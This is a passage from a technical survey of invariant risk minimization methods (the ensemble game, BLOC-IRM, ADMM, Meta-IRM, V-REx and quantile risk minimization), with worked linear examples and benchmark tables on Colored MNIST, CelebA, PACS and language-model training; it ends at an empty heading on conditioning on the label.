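| 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

At turn 4, head 2 would need to be 3 to bring the sum to 1, but its upper bound is 2. Head 1 is already at its limit, so neither head moves again and the spurious feature gets a weight of zero. Without the bounds, the heads would keep growing in magnitude and the sum would keep alternating between $-0.5$ and $1$. ERM would give the feature a weight of 0.25 if both environments had the same amount of data and the feature had the same variance in each.

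If the best coefficients were 0.5 and 1 instead, the heads would stop at $-1.5$ and $2$, with a sum of 0.5. The game therefore gives a coefficient of zero when the environments' best coefficients have opposite signs, and otherwise gives whichever of the two is closer to zero. With a larger bound, the heads reach the same sum after more turns.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar prove this for any number of inputs under three main conditions: the inputs have mean zero and none is a linear combination of the others; each environment's least-squares solution lies within the bounds; and any input whose best coefficient differs between environments is uncorrelated with all the other inputs. Under these conditions, best-response dynamics converge to the equilibrium. Each turn is an ordinary least-squares problem with bounds, and each environment needs at most about $2b/\Delta$ turns, where $\Delta$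 is the smallest non-zero gap between its best coefficients and the other environment's. With best coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and $b = 2$, the limit is about eight turns per environment.

### How close the bounded game gets

The paper's guarantee about the OOD solution assumes that hidden variables influence both the label and the spurious inputs, that the label affects none of the inputs, and that the hidden variables' influence leaves the spurious inputs uncorrelated. Under these conditions, the equilibrium is closer to the intended coefficients than the ERM solution is, for all but a few weightings of the two environments. If every spurious coefficient changes sign between the environments, the equilibrium equals the intended solution.

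Two environments are enough for this, however many spurious inputs there are. But the equilibrium may be only slightly closer. With best coefficients of 0.9 and 1, the game still gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.9. Such an equilibrium also violates the IRM constraint, because it is optimal in only one environment.

The linear example with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ falls outside the guarantee, since $X_2$ is an effect of the label and correlates with $X_1$, but its equilibrium can still be worked out by hand. In both environments, the best coefficient on $X_1$ is one minus the coefficient on $X_2$. Given that, the best coefficient on $X_2$ is 10/11 for $s = 10$ and 20/21 for $s = 20$, and the equilibrium again has the smaller value. It is therefore the regression for $s = 10$, which puts only slightly less weight on $X_2$ than ERM does.

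The bounded game did much better on the two-input test that the unbounded game failed, with coefficients of (0.95, 0.05), compared with (0.63, 0.44) for IRMv1. The label noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2 in the other, which makes the best coefficients on the effect about 0.04 and 0.80. The game's solution used the smaller one, so its success depended on having one environment where the effect was almost useless for prediction.

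A larger experiment had five causes and five effects of the label. The table gives the squared distance between the estimated and intended coefficients at 1,000 samples. A predictor that always outputs zero would have a squared distance of 5.

| What varies between environments | Hidden variables | ERM | IRMv1 | Invariant causal prediction | Bounded game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the label | No | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
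| Noise in the label | Yes | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| Noise in the effects | No | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Noise in the effects | Yes | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.55 |

The bounded game had the smallest error in three of the four settings, including cases its theory does not cover. The comparison was less favourable to IRMv1 than the original synthetic experiment, because there were only two environments and no separate one for choosing $\lambda$. The game needs more data. With 100 samples, its error was between 4.2 and 9.9, higher than ERM's in three of the four settings. This may be partly because every sample size got the same number of passes through the data, so smaller samples meant fewer updates.

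With more than two environments, the game's weight on a spurious feature is a median of the environments' best coefficients, which is the middle one when the number of environments is odd. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar state that the comparison with ERM carries over, but it does not always. Adding an environment with a best coefficient of 0.5 to the pair in the first example gives $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $1$. The extra environment makes the game's predictor worse by raising its weight from 0 to 0.5. The predictor is also worse than ERM's, whose weight is 0.33 if the environments have equal amounts of data and the same feature variance.

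### Heads that disagree

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* questions whether the game learns an invariant predictor, because it uses an ensemble of separate heads instead of one shared head. This objection has little force at an exact equilibrium without bounds, because the average of the heads is then a single permitted head that is optimal in every environment, whether the separate heads are 0 and 2 or both 1.

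The objection is stronger when training ends elsewhere. In the example with one spurious feature, the heads end at $-2$ and $2$, and their sum of zero is not the best coefficient in either environment. The result is useful, but not because the environments agree on a head. Taking a snapshot of an oscillating network does not guarantee agreement either.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues prove that if all the bounded linear heads at an equilibrium lie strictly inside their bounds, their average is invariant. If any head is at its bound, the average may not be invariant. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* changes the training problem so that the heads must be equal.

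### Language models and other uses

Later papers have applied the game to other problems. *FL Games* (2022) adapts it to federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data. The game suits this setting because training each head requires data only from its own environment. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) uses a similar game to explain a model's individual predictions, and relies on the same classical theorem to guarantee an equilibrium.

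Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, apply the game to models that predict missing words. The main body of the model is the shared representation, and each environment, such as news or social media, has its own output head. Training uses a batch from each environment in turn, and each batch updates the body and that environment's head. V-IRM updates the representation only periodically, but Peyrard and colleagues found training more stable when they updated it at every turn. They cite the original paper for the claim that the game converges to a head that is optimal in every environment, but that paper proves only that an equilibrium would have this property.

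In their first experiment, one environment contained clean Wikipedia articles and the other contained the full HTML of Wikipedia pages. They continued training two models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on 120,000 articles and tested them on clean text. The table gives the perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts missing words better.

| Training method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.71 | 3.93 |
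| One head per environment, used separately | 4.65 | 3.74 |
| Averaged heads, all updated on every batch | 4.66 | 3.79 |
| Game | 4.43 | 3.66 |

The game gave the best results for both models. For RoBERTa, however, separate heads without the game gave about 70% of the improvement over ordinary training. The experiment shows that the game can stop noise in one environment from harming predictions in another, but it does not test an unseen environment, because the test text was of the same kind as one of the training environments.

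A second experiment used two environments that differed only in how they used gendered words. The game reduced gender bias more reliably than ordinary training when the altered environment was less than 80% as large as the unaltered one. Above 80%, the two methods were indistinguishable, probably because pooling nearly equal amounts of the two kinds of text already balances the gendered words.

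## Fitting each environment separately under a consensus constraint

The ensemble game gives each environment its own head but does not force the heads to agree. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* adds that requirement in an algorithm called BLOC-IRM, which fits a head to each environment, as the exact IRM problem does, and uses the average of these heads in every environment. The method works only if the separate fits show when a representation relies on a spurious feature, and in the linear example they show this only weakly.

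### How much the separate fits disagree

Suppose the representation computes the single number $X_1 + X_2$. Its variance is $5s + 1$ and its covariance with the label is $3s$, so the best head is $3s/(5s+1)$. This is $30/51 \approx 0.588$ when $s = 10$ and $60/101 \approx 0.594$ when $s = 20$. For $X_1$ alone, the best head is exactly 1 in both environments. The table adds three other features, and its last column gives the summed risk when both environments use the average of the two heads.

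| Feature | Best head, $s=10$ | Best head, $s=20$ | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| $0.983X_1 + 0.1X_2$ | 0.9992 | 0.9996 | 24.5 |
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 0.588 | 0.594 | 6.7 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 1.94 |
| ERM predictor, $(X_1 + 15X_2)/16$ | 0.985 | 1.008 | 1.88 |

All the features except $X_1$ are partly or wholly spurious, yet their heads differ by less than 3% between environments. An exact constraint would reject them all. A solver that tolerated a difference of 1% would accept $X_1 + X_2$ and choose it over $X_1$, because it has a much lower risk.

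Sampling noise can hide differences this small. With 1,000 examples from each environment, the difference between the two heads for $X_1 + X_2$ has a standard error of about 0.009, while the true difference is 0.006. The true difference reaches twice the standard error at roughly 10,500 examples per environment.

### The BLOC-IRM objective

For $N$ training environments, BLOC-IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(w^* \circ \Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_w R^e(w^* \circ \Phi) \right\|^2 \right],$$

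$$\text{where} \quad w^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e w^e \quad \text{and} \quad w^e \in \arg\min_v R^e(v \circ \Phi).$$

The lower level fits a head $w^e$ to each environment and then projects the heads onto the consensus constraint. This projection replaces every head with the average of the heads, which gives the nearest set of equal heads in squared distance. The upper level chooses the representation. The second term of its objective, the stationarity term, measures how far the average head is from being optimal in each environment.

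The stationarity term is essential because averaging alone does not constrain the heads, which have an average however much they disagree. Without this term, the ERM feature in the table reaches a summed risk of 1.876, almost the same as ERM's minimum of 1.875. The paper reports a similar effect on Colored MNIST, where the gradients with respect to the head stayed large in both environments without the term but fell quickly with it.

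In the linear example, the stationarity term is zero for $X_1$ and 0.43 for $X_1 + X_2$, so the weight $\lambda$ must exceed about 54 for $X_1$ to have the lower objective. This threshold depends on the scale of the features, the same problem that led Arjovsky and colleagues to fix the head at 1. Multiplying $X_1 + X_2$ by 0.01 raises the threshold to about 540,000. BLOC-IRM trains the head and does not limit the scale of the features, so a small stationarity term does not establish invariance.

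### Differentiating through the inner fits

A change in the representation affects the upper-level objective in two ways. It changes the features directly, and it also changes the heads that fit them best. The full gradient therefore needs the derivative of each fitted head with respect to the parameters $\theta$ of the representation. If the inner problem has a unique solution and an invertible matrix of second derivatives, differentiating the condition $\nabla_w R^e = 0$ gives

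$$\frac{dw^e}{d\theta} = -\left[\nabla^2_{ww} R^e\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{w\theta} R^e.$$

This is the implicit method. It requires an inner solution and a linear system in as many unknowns as the head has weights.

BLOC-IRM instead uses unrolling, which runs $K$ gradient steps on the head and differentiates the result with respect to $\theta$ by automatic differentiation. This avoids a matrix inverse, but a small $K$ captures only part of the derivative. For the feature $X_1 + X_2$ with $s = 10$, if the head starts at its best value and the step size is 0.002, one step gives about 20% of the true derivative and ten steps give 90%. The experiments all used $K = 1$.

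Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a batch from each environment and compute its features.
2. For each environment, take one gradient step on a copy of the head to lower that environment's risk.
3. Average the copies and set them all to the average.
4. Compute each environment's risk with the average head, and the gradient of that risk with respect to the head.
5. Add the risks and $\lambda$ times the squared gradients, and take one gradient step on the representation.

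With $N$ environments, each update needs $2N$ gradients with respect to the head, followed by a backward pass through the whole network for all $N$ batches. IRMv1 needs the same backward pass but only $N$ gradients with respect to its dummy head. The extra computation is modest because the head is usually a small part of the network, but the inner step must be kept in memory to differentiate through it. For 10,000 updates on three environments, this method needs 30,000 single steps, whereas the exact problem would need 30,000 complete fits.

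With one inner step, however, the fits are separate in name only. After step 3 all the copies are equal, so at the next update they start from the same head $w$. If each takes a plain gradient step of size $\eta$, their average is

$$w - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_e \nabla_w R^e(w \circ \Phi),$$

which is one ordinary step on the average risk with a single shared head. The algorithm never finds out that the separate heads would have ended at 0.588 and 0.594. The two Colored MNIST-style experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, with a separate copy for each head, so the equality is only approximate there. In Zhang and colleagues' tutorial, the same method takes $K$ steps in each environment before averaging, and with two or more steps the fits can diverge.

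### The comparison on seven datasets

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compares BLOC-IRM with ERM and seven other methods: IRMv1, the ensemble game, V-REx, Fishr, BIRM, SparseIRM and IRMv0. Fishr matches the variance of gradients across environments, BIRM adds Bayesian inference, and SparseIRM trains a sparse network. IRMv0 uses the same stationarity term as BLOC-IRM but trains a single head together with the representation.

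The datasets are the following:

- Colored MNIST and Colored Fashion MNIST.
- Colored Object, which links everyday objects to colours.
- CIFAR-MNIST, which pairs photographs of birds and planes with the digits 0 and 1.
- CelebA, where the task is to recognise a smile and hair colour is the spurious feature.
- PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs.

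The first two used a multilayer perceptron and the others ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network.

For the first five datasets, the researchers built 19 test environments in which the spurious feature disagrees with the label from 5% to 95% of the time, in steps of 5 percentage points. For PACS and VLCS, they trained on three environments and tested on held-out data from all four. The table gives the average accuracy over the test environments, followed by the gap between the best and worst accuracies, both in percentage points and averaged over ten runs.

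| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv0 | Most accurate earlier IRM method | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.2 / 90.7 | 68.3 / 2.0 | 68.4 / 1.3 | SparseIRM, 68.8 / 1.7 | 69.5 / 1.0 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 49.8 / 88.6 | 68.8 / 1.5 | 69.1 / 1.4 | IRMv0, 69.1 / 1.4 | 69.4 / 1.1 |
| Colored Object | 41.1 / 86.4 | 64.4 / 4.2 | 62.4 / 5.4 | BIRM, 65.1 / 3.3 | 66.0 / 4.1 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4 / 85.5 | 61.5 / 7.2 | 60.1 / 8.8 | BIRM, 63.0 / 5.2 | 63.7 / 4.9 |
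| CelebA | 72.4 / 10.7 | 72.5 / 10.2 | 72.4 / 10.4 | BIRM, 72.9 / 9.9 | 73.4 / 8.8 |
| VLCS | 63.2 / 12.4 | 62.7 / 12.7 | 62.6 / 13.0 | Fishr, 63.4 / 11.9 | 63.6 / 11.6 |
| PACS | 70.0 / 14.3 | 68.9 / 15.0 | 68.7 / 15.3 | Fishr, 70.2 / 14.5 | 70.3 / 14.7 |

BLOC-IRM has the highest average accuracy on every dataset and the smallest gap on four of the seven. But its lead over the best earlier method is always less than one point, and on PACS and VLCS, variation between runs could explain the lead. On those two datasets and CelebA, ERM is within about one point of BLOC-IRM. The gap is also harder to interpret on PACS and VLCS, since a model may do worse on sketches than on photographs simply because sketches are harder.

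The most informative comparison is with IRMv0, which uses the same penalty as BLOC-IRM. BLOC-IRM improves on it by about 3.6 points on Colored Object and CIFAR-MNIST, by 1.6 on PACS and by about one point or less on the other datasets. Changing the penalty has a larger effect. On Colored MNIST, BLOC-IRM's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 67.1% with the IRMv1 penalty, 63.3% with Fishr's and 62.7% with V-REx's.

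The researchers also trained on data with an uneven mix of labels, digits or colours. All the methods did worse, and BLOC-IRM was the most accurate in five of six tests. In the sixth, Colored MNIST with an uneven mix of labels, V-REx reached 66.5% and BLOC-IRM 66.3%, although the paper describes BLOC-IRM as better in every variation.

### The two-bit example again

The paper argues that BLOC-IRM does not depend on the linear head responsible for IRMv1's known failures. This is true if the head is nonlinear, but if it is only the last linear layer of a network, the two-bit counterexample still applies. If the representation's only feature is the bad predictor $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$, the best linear head on it is exactly 1 in both training environments, because this predictor satisfies the scalar constraint in each. The separate fits then agree, the stationarity term is zero, and the risk is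 lower than for the intended predictor, so an exact solver would choose the bad one.

In a Colored MNIST version of this case, with 10% label noise, BLOC-IRM had an average accuracy of 84.2% and a gap of 11.0 points. ERM had an average accuracy of 83.1% and a gap of 13.8 points, and IRMv1 had 76.9% and 27.7 points. BLOC-IRM did much better than IRMv1, but its 11-point gap means that it still relies on colour. The paper acknowledges that the improvement over ERM is not strong and says that solving this failure was not the main aim.

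### Small batches

Earlier implementations used all 50,000 training images at every step on Colored MNIST. Smaller batches of about 1,000 images improved all seven earlier methods, raising average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed for large batches helped less. The best of them, sharpness-aware minimisation, penalises solutions where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, and it reached 67.6%.

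Smaller batches also brought the methods closer together. IRMv0 rose from 65.4% to 68.4%, and the game's gap fell from 8.8 points to 1.7. The researchers suggest that full-batch training lacks the random variation that helps an optimiser leave a poor local minimum.

Other differences could explain part of the improvement. The full-batch runs made 500 updates, one per pass through the data, while the small-batch runs made about 9,800 updates in 200 passes. The researchers also tuned the settings for small batches but kept the original ones for the full batch. A fair test of batch size would need equal tuning and a comparable number of updates.

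The result also concerns only accuracy. As with the batches in the linear example, squaring one batch average overestimates the IRMv1 penalty. For an ideal classifier that uses only shape, with 512 images per environment and the study's penalty weight of $10^6$, the overestimate would add about 440 to the loss in each environment, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.56. Training with this estimate would push the outputs towards zero. Their signs could remain correct, so accuracy might not show how poor the probabilities had become.

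### Why one test environment can mislead

The usual test on Colored MNIST uses a single environment, where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time ($\beta = 0.9$). With full batches, the game was the most accurate of three methods in that environment, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. Below $\beta = 0.4$, the order reversed. Averaged over all 19 environments, IRMv1 was slightly ahead of Fishr, and the game came last.

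The reversal arises because the game's network used colour in reverse. For a fixed classifier, let $p$ be its accuracy on images whose colour matches the label and $q$ its accuracy on the rest. Its accuracy in an environment is then $(1-\beta)p + \beta q$, which is linear in $\beta$. An invariant classifier has the same accuracy at every $\beta$, but the game's results imply a line that rises from about 61% to 70%, so $q$ exceeds $p$. Using colour in reverse improves accuracy at $\beta = 0.9$, so a test in that environment alone would favour it.

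Because accuracy is linear in $\beta$, two well-separated test environments would give the same information as 19, apart from sampling noise. The average equals the accuracy at $\beta = 0.5$, and the gap is 0.9 times the difference between $p$ and $q$. A classifier that used only colour would have an average of 50% and a gap of 90 points, which is almost exactly what ERM scored.

### Copies and dual variables

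A fixed penalty weight is only one way to handle the constraints. Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into parts and adjusts the price of disagreement between them. They first replace each inner fit with the condition $\nabla_w R^e(w \circ \Phi) = 0$, which is equivalent when the risk is convex in the head. Their full method learns probability distributions over the weights, but the updates are easier to follow for ordinary weights. Each environment has a copy $w_e$ of the shared head $w$ and two dual variables, $u_e$ and $v_e$:

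1. Choose $w_e$ to minimise $R^e(w_e \circ \Phi) + \frac{\rho_0}{2}\|w_e - w + u_e\|^2 + \frac{\rho_1}{2}\|\nabla_w R^e(w_e \circ \Phi) + v_e\|^2$.
2. Set the shared head $w$ to the average of $w_e + u_e$ over the environments.
3. Add the remaining disagreement $w_e - w$ to $u_e$.
4. Add the remaining gradient $\nabla_w R^e(w_e \circ \Phi)$ to $v_e$.

Here $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are fixed weights. The dual variables accumulate the violations, so the pressure on a head grows as long as it violates a constraint. Only step 2 requires communication between environments.

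If the updates converge, steps 3 and 4 imply that the copies are equal and all the gradients are zero. For this, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ can stay finite, whereas $\lambda$ in IRMv1 must go to infinity. With the feature $X_1 + X_2$, no head has a zero gradient in both environments, so the updates cannot converge while the representation stays the same. But in the printed algorithm, the step that changes the representation only lowers the risk and keeps the weights close to their prior distribution. It does not include the dual variables, so it does not directly favour a representation on which the heads agree.

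Alesiani and colleagues designed the method for environments that arrive one at a time, such as hospitals that contribute records in sequence. Data from earlier environments is no longer available, so the algorithm averages the current head with the one from the previous environment. It also penalises the distance between the new and old distributions over the weights.

In this setting, their best result on Colored MNIST was 46.0% in the test environment after two training environments, and 31.0% after ten. ERM, IRMv1, the game and four methods for sequential learning did much worse, mostly scoring below 20%, because they relied on colour. Guessing would give 50%, so the experiment shows less reliance on colour but not recovery of the invariant predictor. It also provides little evidence of how well ADMM would work with all the environments available at once.

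### Learning from a step on another environment

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, also differentiate through an inner update, but test it on different data. Their method, Meta-IRM, adapts a technique from meta-learning, which trains a model so that a few gradient steps suit it to a new task. For each training environment $i$, it takes a step on all the network's parameters $\theta$,

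$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta R^i(\theta),$$

and then measures the risk of $\theta_i'$ in the other environments. The outer update changes the original $\theta$ to lower the sum of these risks plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Since $\theta_i'$ already contains a gradient, this requires second derivatives. With $N$ environments, an update can involve $N$ inner steps and up to $N(N-1)$ outer risks.

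Bae and colleagues argue that the inner step mainly changes the head, even though it does not separate the head from the representation. In their network, the outputs of the first two layers stayed very similar after the step, while those of the final layer changed more.

On Colored MNIST, Meta-IRM reached 70.4% in the test environment, compared with 66.9% for IRMv1 and 68.6% for V-REx. The table shows the results of changing one part of the method at a time.

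| Version of Meta-IRM | Accuracy at $\beta = 0.1$ (%) | Accuracy at $\beta = 0.9$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| No standard deviation term | 73.0 | 64.2 |
| No second derivatives | 62.6 | 59.1 |
| Inner and outer steps on the same environment | 89.3 | 13.6 |

Testing each step on another environment is the most important part. The standard deviation term accounts for another six points at $\beta = 0.9$. The stopping rule also favours similar risks, because it ends training once the standard deviation of the validation losses falls below a threshold.

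Meta-IRM also handled smaller training sets better than IRMv1. With 12,500 images per environment instead of 25,000, it scored 68.3%, while IRMv1 fell to 58.5%. IRMv1's penalty was close to zero at every dataset size, so the optimiser had satisfied the scalar constraint on the training images, but the network still used colour.

An experiment by Bae and colleagues suggests that Meta-IRM does not solve the original bilevel problem, although they describe it as a way to do so. They added a small patch to each image as a second spurious feature. In one training environment colour was wrong 10% of the time and the patch 20%, and in the other they swapped the rates. A rule that follows colour and patch when they agree, and shape when they don't, is invariant across these two environments because it treats the two spurious features alike. The rule would be right for 94.5% of images if colour and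 patch were each wrong 10% of the time, but for only 14.5% if each were wrong 90% of the time.

IRMv1 scored 93.5% and 13.4% in those two test environments, very close to what an exact IRM solver would achieve. Meta-IRM scored 58.1% and 54.5%. It relied much less on the spurious features, which is useful, but a more accurate solution to the IRM problem cannot explain the difference.

In the linear example, by contrast, Meta-IRM would move away from the intended solution. From $(1, 0)$, an inner step with $\alpha = 0.001$ in the environment with $s = 10$ gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.02. This lowers the risk in the other environment from 20 to 19.2, and the outer update then raises the weight on $X_2$ further. The standard deviation term also favours a larger weight on $X_2$, since relying on $X_2$ brings the two risks closer.

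### What the convergence theorems cover

Neither BLOC-IRM nor Meta-IRM has a convergence proof. Alesiani and colleagues state that ADMM in general has no convergence results on their problem. They cite a convergence rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps for stochastic ADMM on convex functions, but IRM with a learned representation is not convex.

Theorems for general bilevel problems usually assume that the inner problem is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is always above some positive constant. Li and Huang (2024) make this assumption in *Provably Faster Algorithms for Bilevel Optimization via Without-Replacement Sampling*. Their algorithm goes through the examples in a shuffled order instead of drawing each one independently. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps to bring the norm of the outer gradient down to $\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for similar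 algorithms with independent draws, although for ordinary shuffling the bound also grows with the size of the dataset. Each step needs three backward passes instead of seven.

IRM does not generally meet the assumption. In the linear example, the curvature of the inner problem is twice the variance of the feature, which goes to zero as the feature shrinks. Zhang and colleagues say that problems with more than one inner solution lack scalable algorithms with a sound theoretical basis. Invariance only requires the inner problems to share a solution. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* claims that each inner problem must have several solutions, but with the feature $X_1$ the single best head in every environment is 1.

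A standard remedy is to add a small penalty on the size of the head, which makes the inner problem strongly convex. But the penalty shifts the best head by a different amount in each environment. With a penalty of $w^2$, the best head on $X_1$ is $s/(s+1)$, which is 0.909 in one environment and 0.952 in the other, so the intended representation would violate the consensus constraint.

Even a theorem that did apply would guarantee only a stationary point, where the outer gradient is zero. With a finite $\lambda$, the gradient can be zero because the risk term, which favours using a spurious feature, is exactly balanced by the penalty term, which opposes it. The predictor at such a point is not invariant, and running the solver for longer would not change that.

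The name "invariant risk minimization" can also mislead in this literature. Li and Huang test their algorithm on a task with that name, which is logistic regression on inputs $c_i$ that the learner sees only through noisy copies $c_{j,i}$. There is one inner problem for each example, not one for each environment:

$$y^{(i)} = \arg\min_y \; \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|y - c_{j,i}\,x\right\|^2.$$

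The solution to the inner problem is the coefficient vector $x$ applied to the average of the copies. For example, if a one-dimensional input has copies 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, the solution is $1.1x$. Shuffled orders converged faster than independent draws on this task. However, the task has no spurious feature whose relation to the label changes between environments, so the result does not show whether the algorithm would recover an invariant predictor.

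## Penalising differences in risk and other substitutes for the gradient penalty

BLOC-IRM, the ensemble game and ADMM keep IRM's test of invariance, which requires one head to be optimal in every environment, but change how training enforces it. Other methods change the test. The simplest is V-REx, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). It compares only the environments' risks.

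### Equal risks

For $m$ training environments, V-REx minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \lambda \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows the risks must become equal. The method fits no heads and takes no derivative with respect to a dummy head. The reasoning is that a predictor that uses colour has lower risk where colour is more reliable, so equalising the risks should remove its reliance on colour. This can raise the risk in the easier environment, which Krueger and colleagues accept for the sake of generalisation.

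A second version, MM-REx, makes the link to unseen environments clearer. It minimises the largest weighted combination of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 and each is at least $\lambda_{\min}$, which may be negative. Ordinary worst-case training allows no negative weights, so it covers only mixtures of the training environments. In the two-bit example with $\alpha = 0.1$ and training environments at $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$, weights of $-5$ and $6$ on the two risks give exactly the risk at $\beta = 0.5$, where colour carries no information. Reversing the weights gives $\beta = -0.05$, which is not a probability, although the weighted risk can still be computed. Krueger and colleagues found the variance penalty simpler, more stable and more effective in practice.

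In the two-bit example, the risk of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + a^2 + b^2 - 2aA\right) - b\,(1 - aA)\,B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are again the correlations of shape and colour with the label. If the risks are equal for two values of $B$, the last term must vanish. What remains is smallest at $a = A$ and $b = 0$, the intended predictor, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Equal risks therefore repair the failure of the scalar constraint here. The bad predictor that satisfies that constraint has losses of 0.151 and 0.167 in the two environments, and V-REx penalises the gap.

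The gap is small, so the penalty weight has to be large. Even at $\lambda = 10{,}000$, V-REx gives colour a weight of 0.046, compared with 0.246 for ERM. Its loss at $\beta = 0.9$ is 0.195, compared with 0.180 for the intended predictor and 0.304 for ERM.

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues and replaced only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
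|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |

V-REx's lead over IRMv1 is smaller than the standard deviation of IRMv1's results, and Krueger and colleagues warn that some of the results in this comparison come from tuning on the test set. The difference was clearer when the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour also changed between the training environments. They tried 340 random settings for each degree of change. Where the change was large, no setting made IRMv1 better than guessing. V-REx did beat guessing, but with only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the settings in the three variants, which does not suggest that it is easy to use.

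### When the label noise differs

In the linear example, the causal predictor has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because the label is noisier in the second. The variance of these risks is 25. For the ERM predictor, which puts 15/16 of its weight on the spurious input $X_2$, the variance of the risks is about 0.0004.

The risk of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is again $s\left[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\right] + b^2$, which is the same for $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only if the term in square brackets is zero. This happens only when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the predictor copies $X_2$ and has a risk of 1 in both environments. As $\lambda$ grows, V-REx moves from the ERM solution towards this predictor, so a heavier penalty makes the result worse.

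Krueger and colleagues derive the same result for a general model with one cause and one effect. They tried to correct for it by subtracting the variance of the label from each risk before comparing them, but report that this did not work. The linear example shows why. The label has variance $2s$, so the adjusted risks of the causal predictor are $-10$ and $-20$, as far apart as before. The adjusted risks are equal only where the bracket is 2, and the predictors with the lowest risk there are zero and $2X_1$. The right quantity to subtract would be the noise variance $s$, which the learner does not know.

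The synthetic tests of Arjovsky and colleagues showed the same pattern. When the noise in the effects varied between environments, V-REx's mean squared error on the weights of the causes was at most 0.007. When the noise in the label varied, with no hidden variables and no scrambling, its error on the weights of the effects was 19.2, compared with 0.10 for IRMv1. Subtracting the label's variance also raised the error on the causes in the easy cases, to between 0.8 and 0.94.

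Assuming homoskedasticity removes the problem. Here, this means that the causal predictor's unavoidable error is the same for every input. If the mechanism that produces the label also stays fixed, the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. Suppose the label noise and $X_1$ each have variance 10 in both environments, while the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in one environment and 5 in the other. The two risks then differ by $4b^2$, so they are equal only at $b = 0$, and minimising the risk gives $a = 1$.

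The environments still have to differ in the right way. If only the variance of $X_1$ changed, every predictor with $a + b = 1$ would have the same risk in all environments, and the one with the lowest risk would put a weight of 10/11 on $X_2$.

Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model whose inputs include all the causes of the label, equal risks are enough to identify the correct coefficients if there are three different interventions on each input, each setting it to a fixed value. Two might not be enough. Suppose a predictor gives one cause a coefficient that is too small by 0.5. If interventions set that cause to 3 and then to $-3$, the predictions are off by 1.5 in opposite directions, so the risk is the same. With a wrong coefficient, the risk is a quadratic function of the chosen value, so it cannot be equal at three different values. Three interventions on each of 20 inputs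 would take 60 environments, so V-REx does not solve the shortage of environments.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, objected that V-REx lacked a theoretical account of what its penalty does. They changed the penalty slightly and derived a scheme for choosing its weight. They claim that the method finds a robust predictor, but finds an invariant one only under certain conditions.

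### Quantiles of the risk

In 2022, Eastwood and co-authors proposed quantile risk minimisation, which treats environments as random draws and minimises the $q$-quantile of their risks, the level that risk does not exceed in a share $q$ of environments. Setting $q = 0.95$ asks for a predictor that does well in 95% of environments, which is easier to interpret than a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10{,}000$.

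With few training environments, the upper quantiles have to come from a fitted distribution. For a normal distribution, the quantile is

$$\text{mean risk} + z_q \times \text{standard deviation of the risk},$$

where $z_q$ is 1.28 for $q = 0.9$ and grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. In that limit the method selects the equal-risk predictor with the lowest average risk. This is the causal predictor on two conditions: its risk must be the same in every environment, and the environments must vary enough that no other equal-risk predictor does as well. The linear example fails the first condition, and the method would copy $X_2$ there, like V-REx. If the quantile came from the two observed risks alone, $q = 1$ would give ordinary worst-case training, with 20/21 on $X_2$.

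The two-bit example meets both conditions, and the intended predictor is the exact minimiser there once $z_q$ reaches 11. This requires $q$ to be within about $2 \times 10^{-28}$ of 1. The average $B$ in training is 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so an environment where colour is uninformative lies 11 standard deviations from the mean. Ordinary confidence levels are too low to include such an environment, and at $q = 0.95$ the predictor would still use colour.

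### Conditioning on the label

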